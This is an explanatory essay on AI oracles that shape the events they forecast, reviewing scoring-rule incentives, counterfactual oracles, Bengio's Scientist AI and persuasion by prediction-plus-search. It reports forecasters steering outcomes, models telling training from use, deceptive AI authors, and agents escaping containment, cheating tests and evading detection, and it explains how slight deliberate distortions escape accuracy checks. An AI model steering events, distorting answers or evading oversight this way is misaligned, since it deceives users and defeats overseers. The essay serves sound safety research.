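Announcing a 98 per cent chance of failure scores at least as well as any other announcement. A system selected for its score would therefore announce 98 per cent, and the bank would almost certainly fail. Across 100 such banks, the expected number of failures would rise from 5 to 98, and the average score would improve by 0.028.

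A predictor that chooses the forecast with the lowest expected score can cause a bank to fail without lying or being hostile to banks. A self-consistent forecast of probability *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when the outcome is nearly certain. If calm depositors left the bank with a risk of only 1 per cent, announcing 1 per cent would score 0.0099 and beat announcing 98 per cent, which would score 0.0196. The bank fails in the original example because its fate is easier to predict when depositors panic than when they stay calm.

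Rubi and Johannes take this logic much further in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. They argue that life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under the control of a hostile AI. An oracle would need enormous influence and the ability to plan far beyond the question it was asked to bring about such a world, whereas the bank example requires only that depositors trust the published number.

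Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* presents the choice between correct forecasts through a story about a start-up whose machine is supposed to predict everything from the weather to politics. An intern points out that the machine will often have several valid predictions, each leading to a different future. The inventor suggests choosing at random. The intern replies that a coin toss could then decide whether nations rise or fall, and wants the machine to select the prediction that leads to the best future. This horrifies the inventor, who thinks the public would never trust a forecaster with built-in views about the best future. In the bank example, choosing the forecast by coin toss would give the bank a 51.5 per cent chance of failing.

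*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes this problem from another in the story, where the machine nudges the world towards being easier to predict. Choosing the bank forecast by its score combines the two problems.

### Exaggeration

In the bank example, the forecast with the best score is at least correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that this is unusual. When the probability of an outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches the probability that results from making it.

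The reason is easy to derive for a yes-or-no question and the Brier score. The expected score simplifies to *p*² + *f*(*p*)(1 − 2*p*). Unless the best forecast is 0 or 100 per cent, the slope of this expression must be zero there, which gives

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f* ′(*p*) × (*p* − ½),

where *f* ′(*p*) is the slope of the reaction function. The left-hand side is the error in the published forecast. It disappears only if *f* is flat at that point, as it is on both sides of the bank's threshold, or if the forecast is exactly 50 per cent.

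For example, suppose that a forecast of *p* makes the true probability *f*(*p*) = 0.56 + 0.2*p*, so that raising the forecast by ten points raises the true probability by two. The self-consistent forecast is 70 per cent, but a forecast of about 77 per cent has the best expected score, even though it raises the true probability only to about 71 per cent. The exaggerated forecast makes the event slightly more likely and therefore easier to predict, which improves the expected score by more than the forecast's error reduces it.

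Oesterheld and colleagues give their own bank-run example, in which the true risk of failure varies smoothly with the announced risk, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are self-consistent. Announcing 10 or 90 per cent gives an expected Brier score of 0.09. Announcing certain failure gives a better (lower) score of 0.054, although the true risk is then only 94.6 per cent.

Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design a rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to the truth as anyone likes, provided *f* is not too steep. But such a rule is impractical because its rewards must be vastly larger at some probabilities than at others. No scoring rule can achieve this accuracy for three or more possible outcomes. Even in the yes-or-no case, the rule favours either the highest or the lowest of several self-consistent forecasts,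 so its designer would in effect have decided whether the bank survived.

### When does training create this pressure?

A forecaster can improve its score by learning to predict the world as it is or by making the world easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering. Training encourages steering if it compares the results that different forecasts bring about, but not if it treats outcomes as fixed while adjusting the forecast.

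Ordinary retraining treats outcomes as fixed. Developers collect data on what happened, fit the model to it, publish new forecasts, and repeat. In the bank example, each new forecast is the failure rate that followed the last one. A first forecast of 20 per cent leads to a failure rate of 5 per cent, so the next forecast is 5 per cent, and later forecasts stay there. Retraining does not move the forecast to 98 per cent, because it never compares the score for 98 with the score for 5.

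A system that starts by announcing a 40 per cent chance of a bank run will cause a panic, learn to announce 98 per cent, and stay there. Retraining therefore removes the incentive to cause a run, but a single false alarm could still start one.

Retraining may also never settle on one forecast. *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper by Perdomo and colleagues that founded this field, gives conditions under which it does. The main one is that the population does not react too strongly to the forecast. For one probability and the Brier score, it is enough that the slope of *f* stays between two fixed limits that lie strictly between −1 and 1. With a slope of 0.2, each round of retraining cuts the distance to the self-consistent forecast by 80 per cent. With the defiant voters, the forecast would flip between 0 and 100 per cent forever.

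When developers select whole systems by their results, they can favor systems that steer the events they forecast. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with population-based training, in which developers train many copies of a model at once. At regular intervals, they replace the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then slightly vary the training settings. A model whose forecasts happen to make later events more predictable will score well and be copied, even if no step in its own training rewarded that influence.

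Their simplest test asked a model to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of the numbers made the other less variable on the next round, so a model could accept a worse score now for a better one later. Models with ordinary training passed the test by ignoring this opportunity, while models with population-based training often failed. In a simulated news service, population-based training also produced recommenders that changed users' interests earlier, faster and by more than ordinary training did.

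Krueger and colleagues tried moving the copies between separate simulated environments, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. The models were small and the settings artificial, but the result matters for oracles because both kinds of training used the same scoring formula, so inspecting the formula would not have revealed the difference.

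*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists other ways the pressure could arise. A model might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score, whether or not its designers intended it to. Competition between companies could also select for steering, since customers may prefer the oracle with the best record without asking how it got that record. The paper proposes making predictors compete in a zero-sum game, in which one gains only what another loses. If a more predictable world improves every predictor's score equally, no predictor gains an advantage by creating it.

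An oracle trained only on past events cannot have influenced them, so Rubi and Johannes point out that the training data cannot show what it will do once people read its answers. It might predict the world as it will be after its answer, or as it would have been without that answer, and both would fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues try to remove the pressure to influence events from their Scientist AI by keeping any signal about the effects of its answers out of the predictor's training.

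### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design in which an answer can affect the world or earn a score, but never both. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question, and the oracle produces an answer that nobody has yet seen.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. This happens rarely, perhaps one time in a hundred.
3. If the draw hides the answer, an automatic system waits for the event, compares the answer with what happened, and gives the oracle its score.
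4. Otherwise the oracle receives a score of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle's reward is *I* × *S*, where *S* is the score for accuracy and *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. Its best policy is to predict what will happen if nobody sees the answer. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) check this design in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* by diagramming what causes what. An ordinary question-answering system has both the ability and an incentive to influence the world through its answers. With this design, the system has that incentive only when nobody reads the answer, which is when it lacks the ability.

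If the bank's risk is 5 per cent when nobody publishes a forecast, the counterfactual oracle gives a forecast of 5 per cent. People who read it stay calm, so it is still correct.

In other cases, a forecast becomes wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that were kept hidden, as intended, but stayed well above zero for those people read.

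The design also requires many questions, because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 questions, and some of the hidden answers may be ones people urgently needed. An automatic system must also be able to check the outcome. To learn whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test it even when the oracle's answer is hidden.

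*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that doesn't require any answers to actually be hidden. The oracle works out its answer using a model of a world in which people always see a blank screen. But it has to predict how people would behave in a situation that never occurs in its data. Holtman suggests using data from periods when people had received answers only to unrelated questions, since those answers told them nothing about the current question.

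Neither version works well if people can get the answer elsewhere. Users with an urgent question may ask it again in different words after the draw hides the first answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question, because the first may then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes show that the original problem returns when two companies each run a counterfactual oracle. If one oracle tells depositors that the bank has a 98 per cent risk of failure, the other will correctly predict 98 per cent even on the assumption that its own answer stays hidden. The result is stable if both oracles announce 98 per cent, but it is also stable if both announce 5 per cent. This is a serious practical objection because several capable AI forecasters are already on sale in 2026.

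Heitzig objects to asking an oracle how likely an event would be if nobody read the answer, because the person asking knows that they will read it. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the oracle's forecast is for a different situation from the real one.

How much this objection matters depends on why the question is asked. Holtman notes that people who ask about future risks want to act on the predictions and make them false. An engineer who asks whether a dam will fail wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, so that repairs can prevent the failure. But a central bank deciding whether to publish a risk estimate needs to know what will happen if it does, and a counterfactual oracle does not predict that.

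### Answers that contain several probabilities

Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers will influence people, and tries to remove its freedom to choose between them. His example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. Announcing either 10 or 90 per cent would make that figure correct. So would announcing 80 per cent, but a slightly different announcement would move the actual probability away from 80. An oracle that picks one of these figures is deciding how likely her company is to succeed, for reasons that her question did not specify.

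The oracle could report a set of probabilities instead. Requiring the set to contain the true probability isn't enough, because the set of everything from 0 to 100 per cent always meets this requirement. The set containing only 10 per cent and the set containing only 90 per cent also meet it, so the oracle would still have to choose among these sets.

Heitzig therefore sets a stricter requirement. A reader may take any part of the reported set seriously and ignore the rest, so the set must contain every probability that could result from such a reading, and no others. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this requirement, which Heitzig proves always exists and lies inside all the others.

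The oracle builds the set of probabilities by starting with the one that would result if it gave no answer. It then works out the probability that would result if the reader heard that value, adds it to the set, and repeats the process for every combination of values found so far. If nobody reacts to forecasts, the process stops at once and gives an ordinary single probability.

Heitzig assumes that the founder would have a 40 per cent chance of success if the AI refused to answer. Hearing 40 per cent discourages people and lowers the chance to 31 per cent, hearing 31 lowers it to 27, and so on down towards 10. The smallest set contains everything from 10 to about 26 per cent, with a few scattered values up to 40. It leaves out 80 and 90 per cent, even though announcing 90 would have raised her chance to 90. A more even-handed version of the rule includes every self-consistent forecast and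 gives a range from 10 to 90 per cent. Hearing that range would give the founder a chance of about 41 per cent.

A range that wide is little help to an investor deciding whether to buy shares. It is still useful because, unlike a single number, it shows that the start-up's prospects depend heavily on what people believe about them.

In the bank example, the smallest set contains only 5 per cent if the risk is 5 per cent when the oracle refuses to answer. But if depositors had come to expect a monthly report, a refusal might cause a panic, and the smallest set would then contain only 98 per cent. The rule removes the oracle's discretion, but the result then depends heavily on how people interpret a refusal.

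The oracle must also estimate how people would react to answers it never gives. People react only to the published answer, so nobody can check the other estimates directly. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

### Choosing by rules written in advance

Bengio and colleagues take a different approach. Heitzig reports that their design separates the network that makes predictions from an outer program that decides which to release. The outer program may choose between several self-consistent answers, but only by criteria that people wrote down in advance and that others can audit. Possible criteria include how well calibrated an answer is, how close it comes to being self-consistent, and how low its predicted probability of harm is.

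In the bank example, the harm criterion selects the 5 per cent forecast. This is better than choosing by coin toss or by score, and outsiders can check that the program followed its rule. Demski's intern wanted the same thing, and the inventor's worry about trust applies here too. Once depositors learn that the oracle gives the less harmful answer whenever it can, some may dismiss its reassurance as public relations and withdraw their money anyway. That would change the reaction function, and 5 per cent might no longer be self-consistent.

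Someone also has to decide what counts as harm under the criteria. Keeping depositors calm protects a sound bank, but it may also keep a badly run one open while its losses grow. An audit can show whether the program followed the criteria, but not whether they were the right ones. An owner who wrote the criteria could also use them to steer events.

Some questions allow a simpler precaution. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using an oracle that gives self-consistent answers only when a question has exactly one such answer and that answer is desirable. *Joint Scoring Rules* notes that a forecast which takes people's reaction as given no longer influences the outcome through that reaction. A regulator could ask how likely the bank is to fail if depositors withdraw a tenth, a fifth or half of their money. The answers would not depend on how depositors responded to the oracle, but the regulator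 would still have to judge how many would withdraw their money.

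## Would a system trained only to predict acquire aims of its own?

An oracle that causes a bank run to improve its score does so because its developers selected it for its score. Some researchers think the problem is more general, and that any system good enough at answering hard questions would end up with aims that nobody gave it and would shape its answers to serve those aims.

Here, a system has an aim if the likely effects of an answer influence which answer it gives. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses a similarly minimal test for whether a system "cares" about consequences. LawZero is the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. If an engineer who wants to repair a bridge and a saboteur who wants to destroy it both ask how much weight it can bear, a system without aims gives them the same figure. A system that aims to keep the bridge standing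 might give the saboteur a false figure. Nobody could then trust its answers about bridges without checking them, even if the false figure seemed helpful in this case.

### Does hard thinking require goals?

People who propose an oracle often suggest that it would need no goals because it would only answer questions. But Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that such an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think".

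A machine asked whether a government will fall within a month cannot follow every possible line of reasoning. It has to choose whether to count likely rebels in parliament, study past crises or look for a better method, and it has to drop lines that lead nowhere. Random choices would almost never produce a superhuman answer, so something must direct them towards answering the question. Yudkowsky concluded that the goal of answering questions must give rise to subgoals, such as acquiring information and improving the system's own code.

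He thought people overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything, although the answer depends on a highly developed brain and a carefully designed watch.

The subgoals become dangerous if they extend beyond the calculation. Acquiring more computers would help to answer the question about the government, and so would blackmailing a minister into revealing his plans. Yudkowsky's example was a universe filled with tiny users asking tiny, easy questions.

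A system can choose between calculations without having any aim in the outside world. A chess program discards millions of lines of play but never tries to obtain a second computer, because its search covers only moves on the board. Yudkowsky's argument shows that a powerful predictor must contain a powerful search. Whether that search also covers ways of influencing people depends on how developers build and train the system. Yudkowsky thought that confining an oracle to answering questions "the way the programmers meant them" was a large unsolved problem, but he did not claim that an oracle was impossible.

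One proposed solution was to give the AI the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers. Yudkowsky objected that no physical machine can meet this goal. A spinning hard drive exerts a tiny, changing gravitational pull on everything nearby, and chaotic processes can magnify such disturbances. If the designers count every outside effect as infinitely bad, every option is infinitely bad, and the system has no basis for choosing between them. The designers would have to specify which effects matter, which would require a good description of what people care about.

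### The dispute over tool AI

Karnofsky was partly attacking this reasoning when he argued in 2012 for software that displays its results and leaves the user to act. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post that reproduces that part of his critique, includes his remark that Google Maps has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise.

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he classed such a tool as an oracle that makes plans and does not modify itself. Their disagreement was partly about terms, since Yudkowsky's oracle had the goal of answering questions, while Karnofsky's tool was supposed to have no goal.

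They also disagreed about how far the Google Maps example applies. A driver cares about only a few features of a route, such as its length and the likely traffic, and can check them on the screen. A plan for curing a disease might have thousands of steps and many side effects, so the tool would have to select which ones to display, and to do that well it needs a good model of what the user would object to. If its developers then reward it for displays that users approve of, they are training it to make plans look attractive. It could acquire an aim this way without ever carrying out a plan.

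Later developments gave each side some support. Large language models acquired very broad knowledge by predicting text, which suggests that a capable system doesn't have to start out as an agent. But companies then trained those models to act. Bengio acknowledged the commercial pressure to do so in an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, saying the world was demanding agents with goals.

### Predicting what a dangerous AI would write

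A text predictor could also produce harmful answers without having any aim of its own, because it may have to predict text by an author who has one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines this risk in a language model that only predicts what text would appear in given circumstances. A user might show the model the title of a paper that solves a difficult problem and ask it to fill in the rest.

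The model then has to work out who probably wrote such a paper. Suppose that 1 per cent of future papers on the problem come from AI systems with hidden aims and the rest from people. A paper by one of these AIs solves the problem one time in ten, and a paper by a person one time in 10,000. Among papers that solve the problem, the share written by the AIs is

(0.01 × 0.1) ÷ (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 91 per cent.

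When a user asks a predictor for something that people almost never produce, the predicted author is much more likely to be a dangerous AI. An accurate predictor would then usually write what that AI would write, including any trap it would hide in the solution. Hubinger and colleagues therefore favoured requests for work that a person could plausibly have done.

An oracle that outputs only probabilities is less exposed to this problem than one that writes plans or code. But the example shows that even a predictor with no aims can be dangerous if it predicts text when the user wants to know what is true.

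### "Someone said x"

Bengio and colleagues make the strongest case that developers can avoid these problems. They accept that current AI systems tend to acquire unintended aims, and blame two stages of training. Developers first train a model to imitate human text, much of which comes from people pursuing goals, and then reward it for answers people approve of. Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, whose training would replace both stages.

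The first change would be to have an automatic process label each record in the data as either a fact or a claim before training. Direct measurements, the results of running computer code and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a claim made by a particular source, with the date and place. In one of the paper's examples, the system learns that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, not that the claim is true.

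The system then has to explain why people made the claims they did. One possible explanation it must consider for each claim is that the claim is true. A single fact, such as a drug being effective, can explain what many doctors, patients and journals have written, so Bengio and colleagues expect such facts to be useful to the system. Users can then ask how likely it is that the drug works, rather than what a doctor would say about it.

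The intended answer is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability that follows from combining some starting assumptions with all the evidence according to the rules of probability. Say the system starts with a 20 per cent chance that a drug works. Two independent researchers report that it does. Each would report this 80 per cent of the time if the drug worked and 30 per cent of the time if it did not. The posterior is

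(0.2 × 0.8²) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.3²) = 64 per cent.

If both researchers worked for the manufacturer and would have praised the drug whether it worked or not, the answer would stay at 20 per cent. A system that only imitated text would probably repeat the praise.

This is also a reply to the worry about dangerous authors. Scientist AI would treat a paper by a deceptive AI as evidence of what that AI wrote, and would separately estimate whether the solution it proposes works.

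### No reward for the effects of an answer

The second change is to the training signal. To remove the incentive to steer events, Bengio and colleagues train the predictor on a fixed set of past records and score it only by how far its answers are from the posterior. Training must not reward, penalise or select a predictor based on what happens when people read its answers.

The rule also applies to the developers' choices. They must not save several versions during training, release them all, and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, because that could select a version that had influenced events. They may add the observed results to a later system's data, but only as ordinary records. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers if asked.

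The paper also states a mathematical version of this condition. Roughly, training must treat two futures alike if they were equally likely given the starting assumptions and the past. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor forecasts any chance between 25 and 75 per cent of an upward move, that forecast becomes the true chance. The predictor could therefore push the number in either direction without giving a wrong forecast.

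Up and down are mirror images in this example. A predictor that respects the symmetry and favours upward moves when the number is at −5 must favour downward moves just as strongly when the number is at 5. It cannot steer the number to 10 from every starting point, because that would require favouring upward moves at both −5 and 5. But it can still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. The condition therefore rules out only some kinds of steering, and Bengio and colleagues have not worked out how much protection it would give in realistic cases.

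### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training only approximates the posterior, so Bengio and colleagues also consider imperfect predictors. They call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount, compared with giving no answers. They assume that a filter withholds answers the predictor itself rates as too risky, so the predictor can cause the harm only if it underestimates the danger of its own answers, usually many times over.

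Their theorem says that, at every stage of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

Both terms depend on sorting possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. Predictors in the same band are about equally inaccurate overall, but they make different mistakes.

*R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' settings are random. *C*_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share of a band.

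If at most one in a billion untrained predictors in any band is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, then the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 100 per cent and therefore uninformative.

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell. The overall chance is an average across the bands, so it cannot exceed that figure either. The theorem is correct, but it is reassuring only if the two numbers are small. Nobody has measured either, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

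### Are the two numbers small?

The case for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a chatbot's replies for danger to users' mental health. To harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or one in 10^20,000.

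This figure is only an illustration. The theorem does not assume that mistakes are independent, which would be a poor assumption because a neural network uses the same internal machinery for many questions. Suppose one in 10,000 networks in some band has a blind spot for slow manipulation. That blind spot might cause such a network to make all 10,000 mistakes, in which case *R*_shell would be at least one in 10,000. With a *C*_bad of 1,000, the bound would then be at least 10 per cent. According to the paper's appendix, dangerous predictors might be much more common if the relevant mistakes hardly affected the loss.

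The case for a small *C*_bad is that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident, for instance if the networks that learn fastest also tended to have a harmful blind spot. This argument is plausible but gives no numerical bound, so it does not show that training produces dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times as often as chance would.

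Researchers could prove a claimed value of *R*_shell wrong by searching for dangerous predictors with similar losses and finding many of them, but failing to find any would prove much less. The relevant comparison also requires sampling untrained networks that happen to be as accurate as trained ones, which is very hard because a random network is almost never accurate.

Readers who doubt the assumption about *C*_bad can rely on a simpler result in the paper. With enough computing power the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is safe if the posterior with its filter is safe. But this result doesn't cover how dangerous the predictor might be before it gets close to the posterior. It also requires someone to check that many answers, each with an acceptable risk, do not together create an unacceptable one. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of a disaster by 1 per cent, the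 odds would end up about 21,000 times higher.

### Objections to Scientist AI

Yudkowsky's argument about choosing what to compute applies here. Scientist AI includes a component called the Explainer, which proposes explanations for the main network to evaluate, because there are too many to check them all. Choosing which explanations to consider is a search with a purpose. Bengio and colleagues accept this purpose but want to confine it to matching the posterior on fixed data. Any learned part that chooses web searches or other tools should likewise be judged only by whether it improves accuracy, not by its effects on the world.

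The hard case is a network that develops an internal search for its own ends even though training never rewarded one. Bengio and colleagues do not rule this out, but argue that such a network would be dangerous only if it made a coordinated set of mistakes, which they expect to be rare. Their answer to Yudkowsky therefore depends on the same two unmeasured quantities.

Another objection is that the system may have beliefs it cannot put into words. More generally, a model may contain information that its answers do not reveal, a problem researchers call "eliciting latent knowledge." For example, a network might predict that a drug will damage the liver because it detects a molecular pattern that no human language has a name for. If someone asks why it made that prediction, its explanation may leave out the pattern.

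Scientist AI partly addresses this by requiring the system to state possible explanations in ordinary language, give each a probability and use those probabilities in its answer. A false explanation that sounds good should then make the answers less consistent and increase the loss. Bengio argued in a talk, summarised in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. Bengio and colleagues concede that some internal beliefs may never appear in the explanations. A hidden process could in principle give sensible explanations for most answers while distorting the few that matter for safety.

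A more practical problem is how to label the training data. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling must achieve but do not provide a working method. Labelling is easiest where there are many measurements and proofs. An oracle that forecasts politics would learn mostly from speeches, news reports and rumours, with few direct observations of what leaders privately intend. Bengio and colleagues assume that the system's ability to distinguish "x is true" from "someone said x" will carry over to such subjects, and say that researchers need to test this.

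*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post about an earlier version of the proposal, questions whether a system can learn causes without intervening in the world to see what changes. This is a real limitation, but a predictor can learn from records of experiments people have run, including the medical studies that Bengio and colleagues want in its data. It would be most serious for questions that nobody has tested by experiment. The post also predicts that a system unable to explore for itself will always be less capable than rivals that can.

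Bengio told Wiblin that Scientist AI might turn out more capable than current systems because its training concentrates on truth. Wiblin replied that, if so, the leading companies would presumably be investing more in it. Bengio blamed their focus on short-term competition and added that he had not yet published the mathematics. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, but training a system as large as the leading companies' models would cost billions.

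### What the safety argument leaves out

The theorem covers only harm from the predictor's own coordinated errors, not deliberate misuse or ordinary forecasting mistakes. An oracle could satisfy every condition and still give a government a mistaken forecast that a war would be short.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents that someone builds using the predictor. Building one would be simple in principle, because a program could choose its actions using the predictor's conditional forecasts. Bengio told Wiblin that similar mathematics could make such an agent safe, but the July 2026 paper leaves this for later work. According to the critical post, an honest predictor could pose a related danger even without such a program. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe a plan that begins with building a powerful agent.

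The paper's guarantee covers a single predictor, not several interacting ones. It also holds only if nobody has chosen the training data or starting assumptions to produce harmful predictions. Someone who did so could make the predictor serve their aims, even if it had none of its own.

### Has anyone tested such a predictor?

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments with a predictor trained in this way. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, says that the team proposes experiments to test its assumptions. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experimental study, which tested existing language models.

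In that study, Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues switched off some of a model's internal signals, or added random noise to them, while it processed one sentence of a text. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, often answered perfectly. Developers sometimes switch signals off during training, so a model might use the traces this leaves to tell training from ordinary use. A model that could do this might behave well only in training. The study does not show any model doing so, but it gives a reason to want safety arguments that do not rely only on observed behaviour.

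The least expensive experiment would be to retrain an existing language model with Scientist AI's data and scoring. Bengio and colleagues say this could provide evidence about whether their methods help. But their design trains a model from scratch, because one that has already learned to imitate people might keep some of the aims it picked up. A successful retraining experiment would therefore support the approach but wouldn't meet the theorem's conditions.

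### Do today's forecasters meet the conditions?

Most leading AI forecasters are built on general-purpose language models, so they do not meet Scientist AI's conditions:

| Condition for Scientist AI | Forecaster built on a general-purpose language model |
|---|---|
| Training data separates facts from claims | The underlying model learned by imitating ordinary text |
| The predictor does not start from an existing language model | The forecaster starts from one |
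| Training never rewards the effects of an answer | Earlier training rewarded answers that people approved of |
| Developers choose between versions using fixed data only | Choosing by results on live questions breaks this condition |

Developers can train a forecaster further on questions whose outcomes are already known, which can't reward it for changing those outcomes. Choosing between versions by the accuracy of their live forecasts is fairly harmless while few people act on the forecasts, but becomes riskier as more people do. Neither practice removes aims that the underlying model acquired earlier.

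There is good evidence that general-purpose models can acquire unintended aims when companies train them as agents. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

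Those agents could run commands and send each other messages, while a forecaster may only be able to search the web and give a probability. The incidents show that a language model can have unintended aims even if it was first trained to predict text, but they do not show that any forecasting product distorts its answers.

Accuracy tests are also a poor way to find such aims. Suppose a forecaster with a superforecaster's record answers 500 questions and deliberately gives one event a 10 per cent chance instead of 90, and the event happens. Its average Brier score rises by only 0.0016, which lowers its ForecastBench index by about a quarter of a point. Changes in the pool of questions can move the index by much more, so nobody would notice the drop.

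## What could the people who control it do with it?

Even if developers overcame all of these problems and built an oracle that answered honestly and had no aims of its own, people would still consult it for their own purposes. A candidate might ask how to win an election, and a dictator might ask which of his officers would join a coup. The oracle would answer both as accurately as it could, so the case for restricting access doesn't depend on the oracle malfunctioning.

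### Prediction plus search

An oracle's owner could use it to influence people by asking about many options and choosing the one with the best predicted result. For example, a campaign manager could have a language model write 1,000 versions of an advertisement, ask the oracle how much each would raise support for her candidate, and run the one with the highest forecast.

Her expected gain depends on three numbers. The first is σ, the standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects, which measures how much better some are than others. The second is *r*, the correlation between the forecasts and the true effects. The third is the number of options, *N*. Assume that forecasts and true effects are jointly normal, so that both follow bell curves and the expected true effect rises in a straight line with the forecast. An option whose forecast is *z* standard deviations above average then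 has an expected true effect *r*σ*z* above average. The highest of *N* forecasts lies on average *m*(*N*) standard deviations above the mean, where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. Compared with picking an advertisement at random, she can therefore expect to gain

*r* × σ × *m*(*N*).

If σ is 2 percentage points of support, the gains are:

| Options | *m*(*N*) | Gain if *r* = 0.2 | Gain if *r* = 0.5 |
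|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.9 points | 4.9 points |

Even a poor forecaster is useful. A correlation of 0.2, as weak as the one between people's answers and those of their digital twins, still adds 1.3 points here, which could decide a close election. But accuracy soon matters more than the number of options. Choosing from ten advertisements when *r* is 0.5 gains more than choosing from 1,000 when *r* is 0.2.

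The formula overstates the owner's gain in some ways. A thousand slight variations on one advertisement amount to far fewer than a thousand options. The forecaster may also be worst at judging the strangest options, which are the ones most likely to get extreme forecasts. And even with a perfect forecaster, the owner would gain only 6.5 points from 1,000 advertisements, because forecasts can help the owner choose an advertisement but can't improve it.

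There is some evidence that AI can badly misjudge the effects of psychological interventions. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models simulate the responses of 59,508 people in 62 countries to 11 such interventions on climate change. The models' estimates of the average effects were off by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 for simple statistical methods. Their estimates were least accurate for people's actions, as opposed to their beliefs. One model's simulated people showed a correlation of 0.39 between belief and action, compared with 0.11 among real people.

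Li and Ji also found that the instructions that made individual simulated answers most realistic usually made the estimated effects less accurate. A campaign that tested its oracle by checking whether its simulated voters resembled real ones could therefore end up with worse estimates of those effects. However, the models were small and are now old, and the owner mainly needs to rank the options correctly. An error that affects every option equally does not change the ranking, and some earlier studies found that simulations could rank effects correctly while exaggerating their size.

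### Political persuasion

Researchers have already tried using prediction and search to change voters' minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a model to predict how much a reply would change the other person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

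This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of models that anyone can download. A small one that could run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter much, meaning that σ in the formula was small.

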